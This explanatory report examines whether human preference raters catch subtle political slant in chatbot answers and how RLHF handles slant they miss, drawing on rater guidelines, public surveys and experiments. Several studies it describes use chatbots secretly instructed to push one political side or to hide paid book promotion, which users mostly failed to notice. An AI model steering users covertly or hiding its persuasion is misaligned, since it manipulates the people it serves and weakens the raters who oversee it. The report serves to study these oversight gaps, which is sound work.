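# Can human preference raters detect subtle slant, and what does preference training do if they cannot?

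## What is subtle slant, and what are preference raters asked to judge?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text by predicting which words are likely to follow a prompt. It first learns from an enormous body of human writing, which is called pre-training. At that stage it tends to reproduce whatever the writing contained, including harmful and biased passages. Developers therefore pay people to compare the model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind of answer those people prefer. This is preference training, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who compare the answers are preference raters, though many papers call them annotators or labellers.

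A lot then depends on what the raters notice. A missing argument is harder to catch than an invented date, because it leaves nothing on the page for a careful rater to look up. An answer to a disputed political question can consist entirely of true sentences, state no opinion, and still lean heavily to one side. This report is about whether raters catch that kind of slant, and what training does with it if they miss it.

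### How preference training works

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the simplest version into four steps, starting from the point where raters have some answers in front of them. With the writing of those answers added, the sequence runs like this:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. A rater reads them and records which is better. If several raters judge the same answers, the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority vote.
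3. The developer fits a reward model to these choices. This is a second model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Fitting means adjusting it until the answers that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.
4. The original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure shifts the original model towards whatever scores well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

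Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and best-of-N selection are two common shortcuts. DPO skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the raters' choices. Best-of-N selection has the language model write N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward score, without changing the model itself.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. For each of some 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. In the final step, OpenAI trained the model on another 31,000 prompts, with the reward model, not people, scoring its answers. Whatever the contractors tended to reward or overlook therefore also shaped answers they never saw.

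The rater's verdict also records only which answer is better, not why, as Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) stress in *Alignment Tampering*. If a rater picks an answer because it is clearer, and that answer also leans to one side, the lean gets the same credit as the clarity.

### Slant, and an example of it

Slant is a systematic lean towards one side of a disputed question, whether through what an answer says, leaves out or stresses, or through how it is worded. Slant is subtle when it comes only from framing, emphasis or omission, with no false statement and no declared opinion. Framing is the choice of wording, order and emphasis that makes some considerations stand out over others. Order alone can create slant, as in a sentence that Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) give in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*: "While his speech was received well, it included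 several controversial claims". Swapping the two halves makes the speaker come off better, though the words are the same.

Subtle slant is easy to confuse with having opinions. Researchers often measure opinions with quizzes. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, used the Political Compass Test, which measures agreement with 62 statements. A model could score in the centre on that test and still regularly write one-sided answers. It could also hold strong opinions without being slanted. Phan and colleagues point out that a strong stance need not be a bias, so long as whoever holds it applies it consistently.

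Suppose a user asks whether a city with rising rents should adopt rent control. The two answers below are inventions, for illustration only, and they keep to general claims. Here is a balanced one:

> Rent control limits how fast landlords can raise rents. Tenants in controlled flats usually pay less than they otherwise would and are more likely to stay in their homes. Some landlords respond by selling or converting flats, or by spending less on upkeep, which can leave fewer flats for people still looking. Many economists doubt that rent control makes housing cheaper across a whole city. Supporters reply that security for existing tenants is worth having in itself. A lot depends on the design, such as whether new buildings are exempt.

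And here is a subtly slanted one:

> Rent control limits how fast landlords can raise rents. Some landlords respond by spending less on upkeep, or by selling or converting flats, which can leave fewer flats for people still looking. Many economists doubt that rent control makes housing cheaper across a whole city. Newcomers can be shut out while established tenants, some of them well off, hang on to cheap flats. Supporters claim that it protects tenants, although it does nothing directly for people without a controlled flat. Cities can also tackle high rents by allowing more building.

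The two answers are almost the same length. Every sentence in the slanted answer is true, and three of its six sentences appear word for word in the balanced answer.

The slant comes mostly from selective inclusion. The best point in favour of rent control, that tenants pay less and get to stay, appears only as something supporters "claim", not as a fact. Order and emphasis add to the slant, since rent control's drawbacks take up the first half and the supporters get one sentence near the end. "Shut out" and "hang on to" are loaded phrases. The caveats are uneven, since the supporters' point is followed by an "although" while the economists' doubts and the proposal to build more have no qualification. The burden of proof is uneven too. Rent control is faulted for the people it doesn't reach, but nobody asks what new building would do for a tenant whose rent goes up next month.

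A writer could just as easily slant the answer the other way with the same facts, by opening with the family that keeps its home, mentioning the economists only in a subordinate clause, and leaving out the person who is still looking for a flat.

The two answers above are a mixed pair, meaning one slanted and one balanced answer to the same question. The rater has to choose between them without being told which is which.

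### Why "neutral" is itself disputed

An advocate of rent control might object that even the balanced answer is slanted, because it gives the economists a sentence to themselves and treats security for tenants as a reply when it could have been the starting point. These are fair complaints, and there is no neutral standpoint from which to settle them. AlgorithmWatch's *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, a set of guidelines for people in government, similarly notes that policy advice can frame a problem as a matter of efficiency or of equity, and that the two framings point towards different policies.

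In practice people use one of three yardsticks, and each has a hole in it.

One measure of slant is perception, which means showing readers the answer and asking whether it leans. This is cheap and democratic, and it makes sense if the worry is public trust, but the result depends on who the readers are. It also can't be the only measure of subtle slant, because a slant that nobody notices scores zero.

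Another standard is symmetry. An answer is fair if the model would treat the opposite side the same way, with as much detail, as many caveats and as much willingness to help. Phan and colleagues use this standard, and so does Anthropic, the company behind Claude. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic defines political even-handedness as giving competing viewpoints equal depth and engagement. Symmetry is useful because a tester can check it without deciding who is right about an issue such as rent control. But Phan and colleagues note that a model can look symmetric in tone just by hedging everything. Equal treatment also produces false balance when the evidence favours one side.

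The remaining standard is faithfulness to the evidence, which means giving each claim the weight that the research supports. This avoids false balance, but someone has to decide what the research supports, and research can't settle every part of the question. Studies can estimate how many flats landlords withdraw from the market, but not how much a sitting tenant's security is worth compared with a newcomer's chance of finding a home.

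Different standards for slant can give different verdicts on the same text. If the evidence that rent control fails to lower rents across a city were overwhelming, an answer that gave both sides of that question equal space would meet the symmetry standard but not the evidence standard.

The choice also affects what counts as a rater's mistake. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' own judgement to new cases, supplying evidence about some fact or about what the community thinks, and exercising authority as representatives of the public. If raters stand in for designers who want balance, a missed slant is an error. But a slant that the whole community overlooks is correct data if the raters' job is to report what the community finds acceptable. Coyne complains that developers rarely make clear which role they have in mind.

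### What companies tell their raters

OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. The instructions for the final evaluations defined a truthful answer as one that contains accurate information and doesn't mislead the user. A strict reader could count subtle slant as misleading, but the examples are all about facts: made-up details in a summary, false statements about the world, and failing to reject a question's false premise.

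The raters also filled in a form for each answer, with an overall score from 1 to 7 and eleven yes-or-no items. Two items, "Expresses opinion" and "Expresses moral judgment", are closely related to slant, and another covers denigrating a protected class, but none covers leaving out a side. The slanted rent-control answer never states an opinion, so raters would mark none of the items against it.

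Political argument was a small part of the raters' job. About 8% of the reward model's prompts asked for opinionated content, and about 1% asked for a moral judgement. OpenAI also screened its raters for how well they spotted sensitive material, including political material. That test selected people good at noticing content likely to provoke strong negative feelings, but subtle slant provokes little reaction.

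*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that its raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which it describes as quite high. This agreement doesn't show that they could detect slant, because raters who all miss the same omission also agree.

The fullest recent public guidelines come from a leaked Apple document. Search Engine Land's *Apple's Preference Ranking Guidelines* summarises the confidential 170-page document, which dates from January 2025. Apple has its raters score each answer on following instructions, language, concision, truthfulness, harmfulness and overall satisfaction, but not on balance. The raters then compare answers head to head.

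Under this scheme, both rent-control answers do what the user asked, in clear language and at about the same length. Both are truthful, since Apple defines truthfulness as factual correctness plus fidelity to any material the user supplied. Harmfulness covers "bias", but lists it with hate speech and bigotry, and it covers emotional manipulation, which barely describes a paragraph about landlords. Only satisfaction gives raters a clear way to penalise the slant, because it depends partly on whether an answer covers all the important parts of the request. A rater who knows that rent control helps tenants stay put could mark the slanted answer down for leaving it out, but has to supply the missing argument from memory. A rater who doesn't know it could even prefer the slanted answer, because the concision rules penalise irrelevant background and an unfamiliar counterargument can look irrelevant.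 For close calls, Apple suggests that raters ask which answer they would rather receive, which does little to stop them from favouring their own politics.

Apple may have since given its raters more direction on politics. MobileSyrup (2025) relays a Politico report that later guidelines called for greater care on diversity programmes, elections and vaccines after Donald Trump returned to office. Apple denied the report, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*. Even if Politico's account is right, flagging a topic as controversial does not teach raters to spot a one-sided answer about it.

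Developers have standards for balance, but they wrote them for the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's public document on how its models should behave. That document makes objectivity a default that only an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI also says its models should avoid "steering users with an agenda", and it acknowledges that they don't yet fully match the document. Preference training can teach the model these standards only if somebody in the process can tell a balanced answer from a slanted one.

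The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also omits slant when it discusses problems with rater data. It lists common sources of error: raters' preference for long answers and for fluent but wrong ones, conflicts between helpfulness and safety, and standards that drift over time. For fluent but wrong answers, it recommends fact-checking, expert labels and retrieval of sources, but fact-checking would not correct the slant in the rent-control answer.

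### How long raters spend

There is little public information on how long raters have for each assessment, and much of it concerns Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. In 2023, contractors told Bloomberg that they sometimes had as little as three minutes for an assessment on subjects like medical doses and state law, The Daily Upside reported. Some earned as little as $14 an hour and had minimal training, according to Fortune (2023). Under the guidelines, they were to rely on what they already knew or on a quick web search, and did not need "to perform a rigorous fact check", as quoted in Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*.

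These complaints come from one company's contractors more than three years ago, so they can't represent the whole industry. But a worker who rated the output of Google's AI products also complains in a more recent Guardian article, which Slashdot excerpts under the title *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*. The worker says that raters typically get as little information as possible, or that guidelines change too fast to apply consistently. Some raters do have relevant skills. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) describes how the gig platform Outlier recruits journalists, who should be better than most people at noticing when a response leaves out one side of an issue.

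Hurry probably makes it harder to spot omissions than errors, because finding an omission requires thinking about the topic as well as reading the text. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can also push many raters' judgments in the same direction at once, in which case adding raters gives the developer less independent information than their number would imply. The paper presents this as a plausible and testable risk and does not claim to have measured it.

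A more basic doubt is whether raters have a settled view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up a preference on the spot, especially on questions of value. Using two existing datasets, they found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, even though raters have instructions about harm.

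### One-sided answers in deployed models

None of this would matter much if models never produced slanted answers in the first place. In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six leading chatbots and sorted the arguments in their answers into left-leaning and right-leaning. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the shares of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments:

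| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in the other 93% of cases, and Claude in the other 57%. GPT-5.5 gave an exclusively right-leaning answer only once. Arya, which Gab markets as built on conservative principles, still produced left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Hindi (2026), in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, a University of Michigan notice, reports the same overall pattern for ChatGPT and Gemini.

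The Post's percentages shouldn't be read as the rate of one-sidedness in ordinary conversations, because AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* says that the Post limited answers to 30 words. A model with room for only one argument has to pick one, and the same model might well present both sides in a longer answer. The limit can't explain everything, since Gemini nearly always fitted both sides in, and a lack of space doesn't explain why the omitted arguments came so consistently from the right.

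The Post's test also measures more than subtle slant, because it looks at which arguments a model selects, and some of that selection is open. For example, readers can easily see the slant when GPT-5.5 backs higher taxes on the wealthy and single-payer healthcare. The test also doesn't show that preference training caused the lean. The Decoder suggests that Grok leans left because it learned from the same data as its competitors, or from their outputs. But Grok's exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights matches the public stance of xAI's owner, Elon Musk, and looks more like the result of a deliberate intervention.

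The Post's scoring is based on symmetry, which is uncomfortable for a question like whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the American economy, and the Post counts this as balance. The Decoder objects that on some of the topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or universal human rights, and that a chatbot that presented it anyway would be treating facts or basic rights as relative.

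## Do people notice when an AI's answer leans to one side?

The Washington Post sorted the chatbots' arguments itself, so its test doesn't show whether ordinary readers would have noticed the slant. Several research teams have studied this, and their results appear to conflict, mostly because they asked different questions and pooled different numbers of judgements. Thousands of Americans, taken together, judged that most chatbots lean left. But nearly half the people who talked to a deliberately biased chatbot did not call it biased, and when a chatbot quietly promoted certain books, most customers didn't notice.

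### When researchers ask which way an answer leans

The largest study is by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. According to Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, they put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies. They then showed the answers in pairs, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans and asked about partisan slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* reports 180,126 judgements in total. That is 18 per person, and about 250 for each combination of model and topic.

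On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger left lean than Democrats did, but even Democrats saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies. Respondents saw the strongest lean in OpenAI's models, about four times that of Google's. Hall's essay *AI’s Political Architecture* describes a rerun with models released by late summer 2025. Respondents again rated every major model except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, and they rated Grok furthest left.

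So people can sense slant, at least collectively and when asked about it. Many Democrats agreed, so the result is hard to attribute to Republican suspicion. But the survey can't show how often people detect slant correctly, because nobody planted the slant and there are no known correct answers to check their judgments against.

Some of the slant was also obvious. On the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba gave an answer in favour of abolition, on the grounds that execution leaves no second chance, and left out victims' families and the possibility of deterrence. Harrison reports that respondents saw the answer as left-leaning, but they could have judged that from its conclusion without noticing either omission.

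Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed the models to be neutral. According to Polarization Research Lab, this reduced the perceived lean, particularly among Republicans, and made users more satisfied. The neutral answers contained more words like "balance", "careful" and "complex". One of them, from a Google model, gave strong arguments for and against the death penalty. But the vocabulary is a bit worrying, because if readers judge neutrality partly by cautious words, a one-sided list of arguments that opens by calling the issue complex might pass as neutral.

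When researchers plant the slant themselves, they can check whether people identify it correctly. In *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025) had seven fairly small models write articles for economic news headlines. They prompted the models to write as a socialist journalist, as a capitalist journalist, or with no specified perspective. Ten annotators labelled 500 of the articles as socialist, capitalist or neutral, using written guidelines with examples from real news outlets. The researchers had blanked out giveaway words such as "socialism". The annotators' majority label matched the prompt 75% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing.

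That is a good score, but the conditions made slant easier to detect. The prompts explicitly asked the models for slant, and the results often weren't subtle. One socialist article, for example, blamed a volatile market on a system that puts profit first. The majority label also doesn't show how often individual annotators were wrong. But the models may have caused some of the errors. If a model was told to write as a capitalist and produced a bland article, an annotator who called it neutral described the text correctly but was marked wrong. Scores ranged from 63% for articles by Google's Gemma to 87% for articles by Microsoft's Phi, which suggests that some models followed the prompt better than others.

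People also tend to notice overt bias. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) describes a user study of manipulative chatbot behaviour. Many participants doubted that a politically slanted answer about an election was neutral, and they overwhelmingly recognised unsolicited recommendations for Amazon products as advertising.

### When nobody tells them to look

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested political slant on people who weren't expecting it. The researchers recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and randomly assigned each a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The biased versions had a hidden instruction to respond as a "radical right US Republican" or a "radical left US Democrat", without using words like "conservative" and without speaking in the first person. The researchers chose "radical" partly because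 it hid the bias better than the alternatives they tried.

Each participant talked to the model about two obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. They also played a mayor who had to divide spare money among schools, welfare, public safety and veterans, with advice from the model.

One conversation in the paper's appendix resembles the slanted rent-control answer. A Republican asked the conservative version of the model about multifamily zoning, which sets aside land for buildings such as blocks of flats, and liked the idea because it would help people who can't afford to buy. The model never stated an opinion of its own. It wrote that this zoning could provide more housing, then brought up overcrowding, traffic, property values and the character of neighbourhoods, always as the beliefs of "some" or "opponents". When the participant replied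 that it depended on the location and the rent, the model gave more of the opponents' objections. The participant wrote, "You make some great points", and withdrew their support.

The budget conversations fit the same pattern. Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 label the persuasion techniques in them and found no significant difference between the biased and neutral versions. But the framing differed, as the conservative version emphasized safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one emphasized a more equitable society.

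At the end, participants answered a direct question about whether the models "were biased in any way". Of those who had talked to a biased version, 54% said "likely yes" or "definitely yes". By comparison, about 15% of those who had talked to the neutral version called it biased. Fisher and colleagues don't state the second figure, but it follows from their appendix tables. Of all 299 participants, 195 judged their version correctly, and 101 of these had a biased version, so the other 94 had the neutral one. The neutral group had 111 members, so the remaining 17 called the neutral model biased.

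The gap between 54% and 15% means that people were picking up a real difference. Given an even mix of biased and neutral models, participants like these would judge about 69% of them correctly. They would probably do better if they could compare the two versions. Under signal-detection theory, a standard way of modelling such judgements, if people's impressions of the two versions vary along bell curves of equal width, someone equally perceptive who had tried both and knew that one was biased would pick it out nearly 80% of the time.

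This is much better than the 54% suggests, but it probably overstates how well preference raters would do. The participants had exchanged at least nine messages with the model over three conversations, and the question about bias prompted them to think about it. A rater typically sees a single pair of answers and isn't asked about bias. The study is also small, so the 54% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, and GPT-3.5 is a very old model. A current model could probably hide its lean more skilfully when instructed to.

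People seem to notice slant even less when they are busy with a task of their own. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Science Advances, March 2026), Williams-Ceci and colleagues had 2,582 people write short essays on disputed issues, such as standardised testing and the death penalty. Some of them had an AI assistant that suggested ways to complete their sentences, always in favour of one side. About three-quarters of this group called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

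That result should not be read as a detection rate of a quarter, because the phrase combines two judgements, and a writer may find a suggestion reasonable without having thought much about balance. The first experiment also provides no false-alarm rate for a balanced assistant, since its comparison groups either wrote without help or read a fixed list of the same arguments. Still, the result is striking because some suggestions were blatant. When one participant typed "In my view", the assistant continued with a claim that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment.

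The best evidence on concealment comes from a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 keen ebook readers choose a book to receive, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. They promoted these books in five ways.

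| Type of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, neutrally described | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot, with instructions to conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

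The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who reported no bias scored zero, and most of the zeros came from people who never suspected any. Only 22.3% of participants with the persuading chatbot and 14.6% of those with the concealing one reported bias. Those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot was promoting, 80% of the time with the persuading chatbot and 68% with the concealing one.

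Concealment made the promotion both weaker and harder to notice. But the concealing chatbot still led people to choose sponsored books at twice the chance rate, and about 85% of them reported no bias. People may be less on guard when choosing a novel than when reading about rent control. But this is the only one of these experiments that varied how well the model hid its bias, and people noticed the bias less when it was better hidden.

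### Do warnings help?

Telling people that an answer may be slanted does not seem to help much, though most of the evidence concerns the answer's influence on their opinions, which is not quite what matters for rating.

In the second autocomplete experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before the writing task. They warned some participants about the bias in advance and told others about it straight afterwards. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that neither approach reduced the shift in attitudes. "Nothing helped", said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. In the first experiment, the shift was nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and it appeared even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted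 none of the suggested words.

Noticing the bias unprompted didn't seem to protect people. On average, Democrats who took budget advice from the conservative version of GPT-3.5 moved 5.7 percentage points of the money away from schools, and Republicans who used the liberal version moved 6.6 points away from public safety. Fisher and colleagues found no significant evidence that people who recognised the bias moved less money. They caution that the study may have been too small to detect such an effect. They also couldn't randomly assign who noticed, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. The researchers found hints that people who know more about AI are less susceptible, but only in some comparisons.

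In the table above, the detection score roughly doubled with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, from 17.9% to 35.1%. The share of people who chose a sponsored book fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant change. Many people either ignored the labels or saw them and picked the book anyway. The result on choices bears most directly on raters, because preference training records choices.

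But the shoppers had no particular reason to avoid a sponsored book, since it could still be a good one. A developer could give raters a rule as well as a warning, such as marking down any answer that leaves out the best argument for one side. Raters could apply that rule even if the answer had persuaded them. None of these experiments tested a rule like this.

### Do people like slanted answers less?

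A person can rate an answer highly without considering whether it leans to one side. Participants in two studies answered questions about both quality and bias, and the results seem to conflict.

In the survey that Hall describes in *AI's Political Architecture*, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave much higher quality ratings to answers that seemed unslanted. Partisans rated slant toward their own side less harshly, but they still preferred no slant. This is good news for preference training, but it applies only to slant that people perceived, and the survey had already prompted them to think about slant. People may also be quicker to see bias in an answer they already think is poor, which could explain part of the result.

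In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) got the opposite result with hidden adverts. They built a chatbot that worked products into its answers, and had 179 people use a version with no adverts, unlabelled adverts or labelled adverts. Participants rated the answers with unlabelled adverts as more credible and more helpful than the answers with none. When the adverts were labelled, participants found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. Even with a disclosure on the screen, 49% noticed no adverts. Participants often saw that the chatbot had mentioned a product but didn't think of it as advertising.

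The adverts themselves may not have caused the higher ratings. The advertising chatbot also built a profile of each user from their messages, and users may have liked answers that seemed to suit them. Different people rated the different versions, so nobody chose between an answer with an advert and the same answer without one. But a preference rater's verdict would also combine their reactions to the advert and to the apparent tailoring.

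The book experiment suggests something similar. After choosing, participants could swap their book for a dollar. Those whom a chatbot had tried to persuade kept their book about as often as everyone else. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by only about five percentage points. Most of those who had kept their book were still happy with it.

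The two studies can both be right, because raters mark an answer down for slant only when they notice it. How well the balanced answer does overall therefore depends on how many raters notice the slant.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of raters notice the slant in a mixed pair and always choose the balanced answer. The other 90% judge by style, and 60% of them prefer the slanted answer because it sounds more confident. The balanced answer then loses with 46% of the votes (10% plus 36%). It would win with 58% if 30% of raters noticed the slant, and it would tie if one in six did. Some raters who notice a slant will agree with it, so the true break-even point would be higher.

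### One rater and a thousand judgements

The other big difference between the survey and ordinary rating is the number of judgements. Suppose that people asked to find the slanted answer in a mixed pair get it right 55% of the time, and that their errors are independent. This is how often a majority vote would be right:

| People judging the same pair | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
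| 1 | 55% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

If each judgement has a 55% chance of being correct, the expected number of correct ones in 1,000 is 550. The standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation, is the square root of 1,000 × 0.55 × 0.45, or about 16. A tie at 500 would be more than three standard deviations below the expected result, so the majority would very rarely be wrong. But a single judgement is barely better than a coin toss, and using the majority verdict of three people instead adds only about two percentage points. Reaching 95% accuracy would take roughly 270 people judging the same pair.

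The survey and the detection experiments can therefore both be right. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had about 250 judgements for each model on each topic, so they could find a lean that most respondents would have struggled to identify reliably in any one comparison. Preference training rarely has that many people judging the same thing. For InstructGPT, one contractor at a time ranked the answers to a prompt.

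The 55% is only an illustration, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If raters were right 80% of the time, as the estimate from Fisher's experiment suggests for people who know what to look for, a majority vote of three would be right about 90% of the time. Making each rater a bit better at spotting slant could therefore be cheaper than hiring hundreds more.

People's errors in a crowd may also not be independent, a weakness that the table leaves out. The people may share working conditions, or nobody on the panel may have heard the missing argument. The survey had an advantage here because its respondents came from both parties.

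The other weakness is that a large crowd magnifies whatever tendency its members have, including a bad one. In the invented example where the balanced answer got 46% of the votes, a single rater would choose the slanted answer slightly more often than not, but a thousand independent raters would give it a majority more than 99% of the time. Asking more raters which answer is better wouldn't show whether either one is slanted.

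Something similar can happen even if only one person judges each pair. The reward model learns from thousands of pairs, so it can pick up a tendency too faint to see in any single comparison. That tendency could be a preference for balance or for features that tend to accompany slant.

### Working raters

No published study seems to have shown working preference raters pairs of one slanted and one balanced answer and counted how often they chose the slanted one. These experiments used survey respondents, online volunteers, book buyers and annotators with a guide to ideological labels.

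It's unclear whether working raters would do better or worse than Fisher's participants. They have practice reading model answers closely. Unlike Fisher's participants, who saw only one version, they also see two answers side by side, so a balanced answer can alert them to an argument that the slanted one leaves out. But they are often in a hurry, and the known guidelines don't require them to assess balance.

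A developer could test whether its raters notice slant fairly easily by adding pairs of one slanted and one balanced answer to their normal work, with the two answers matched for length, accuracy and style. Half of the raters would answer the usual question of which answer is better, and the other half would say which one leans. If the second group identified the slanted answers and the first group preferred them, the developer would know that its raters can see the slant and that the problem is the question it asks them. If neither group could tell the answers apart, rewording the question wouldn't be enough.

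## Why are missing arguments harder to notice than false statements?

Even a careful rater may fail to tell the two rent-control answers apart. A rater can look up a doubtful date, but nothing in the slanted answer points to the missing sentence about tenants who pay less and keep their homes. To notice the omission, a rater has to know that argument already, think of it while reading, and decide that it belonged in the answer.

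Missing arguments are harder to notice than false statements because every answer leaves out nearly everything. Six sentences on rent control might make ten claims, and a patient rater could check them all. But the list of things they don't mention is endless, and most of it doesn't belong in the answer, so an omission isn't a warning sign in the way that a wrong date is.

People also miss plausible false statements, but a rater with more time can catch more of them by checking more of the text. Rereading the slanted answer helps little unless the rater thinks of the missing argument. Psychologists and economists have studied how often people think of missing information, mostly using court cases, broken cars and numbered balls.

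### Knowing that something is missing is not enough

One remedy would be to tell people that they have heard only one side. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) tested how well people allow for this. They gave students short summaries of legal disputes. In one, a union representative sued a drugstore for false arrest after a manager had him handcuffed for talking to staff on the shop floor. Some students read the background and one side's arguments, then predicted how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. The jurors were other students, who had read both sides and voted.

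Brenner and colleagues made the missing arguments about as easy to notice as they could. They told students repeatedly that the jurors had seen both sides. The arguments added no facts to the background, and anyone could have guessed most of them. The drugstore, for example, argued that the union contract let it keep representatives off the shop floor, which the background had already mentioned.

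Students still leaned towards the side they had read. Across six cases, those who saw only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, and those who saw only the defendant's predicted 9.5. When actors delivered longer versions of two of the cases on video, the averages were further apart, at 12.6 and 7.7.

The one-sided readers were also slightly more confident. Each student gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. In the written cases the range averaged 10.4 votes for students who saw one side and 11.1 for those who saw both. The difference is small, but the one-sided readers should have given wider ranges, since they had an extra source of uncertainty and their predictions were no more accurate. Brenner and colleagues suggest that confidence depends on how coherent the available information is, and one side's story is more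 coherent than two conflicting ones.

The bias was largest when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments, as they tend to on the political questions where balance matters most.

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) used numbers instead of persuasion. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants at the University of Bonn earned money for guessing their average. Each participant saw one of the six numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding some from the other side if there were fewer than three, and hid the rest. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it.

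In one round, the participant saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. Two numbers were missing, and both had to be below 100, so the best estimate for each was 70. The calculation is short:

- With the hidden numbers: (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110
- Without them: (150 + 110 + 150 + 110) / 4 = 130

A comparison group saw the same four numbers plus two 70s in place of the hidden ones. They guessed 110 on average, while the participants with hidden numbers guessed 119. But of the 224 people in three versions of the experiment, about a third adjusted correctly, 51 behaved as if the hidden numbers didn't exist, and most of the others were inconsistent from round to round.

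People treat the evidence in front of them as a fair sample, even when someone or something has chosen it. This error is called selection neglect, and Little (2024) uses it in a review to explain a variety of political misperceptions.

### Out of sight, out of mind

Enke's results mostly suggest that many participants never thought of the hidden numbers. He tested in several ways whether they had instead remembered the numbers but found the correction too hard, and the simpler explanation mostly fit better.

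He asked some participants what average they would expect from ten numbers all above 100, and from ten all below. Almost 80% got this right, so most people could do the necessary calculation. In another version, the computer hid numbers at random, so participants had no selection to reason about and only had to remember that the hidden numbers existed and averaged 100. They neglected the hidden numbers just as much.

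Enke also varied how hard it was to average the visible numbers. Some participants might see 150, 104, 148 and 114, while others saw 130 four times. In both cases every hidden number was a 70, so correcting for them was equally easy. But participants with the harder numbers neglected the hidden ones considerably more, even though they spent longer on the task. Averaging the visible numbers seems to have crowded out thinking about the hidden ones.

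Raters have a lot to check. Apple's leaked guidelines, for example, require six scores for each answer. This checking directs raters' attention to the words in the answer.

People who know a subject well can also miss what has been left out. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied diagrams that sort the reasons a car won't start into branches, such as a flat battery or a defective fuel system, with a final branch for "all other problems". People saw either a full diagram or one with several main branches missing, and estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch.

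If the missing branches account for, say, 40 failures in 100, people with the shorter diagram should move those 40 to "all other problems", but mostly they didn't. Fischhoff and colleagues describe people as "quite insensitive" to what the diagram left out, and this was true of experienced garage mechanics as well as college students. The mechanics surely knew that cars have ignition systems, but a diagram without one didn't prompt them to think of it.

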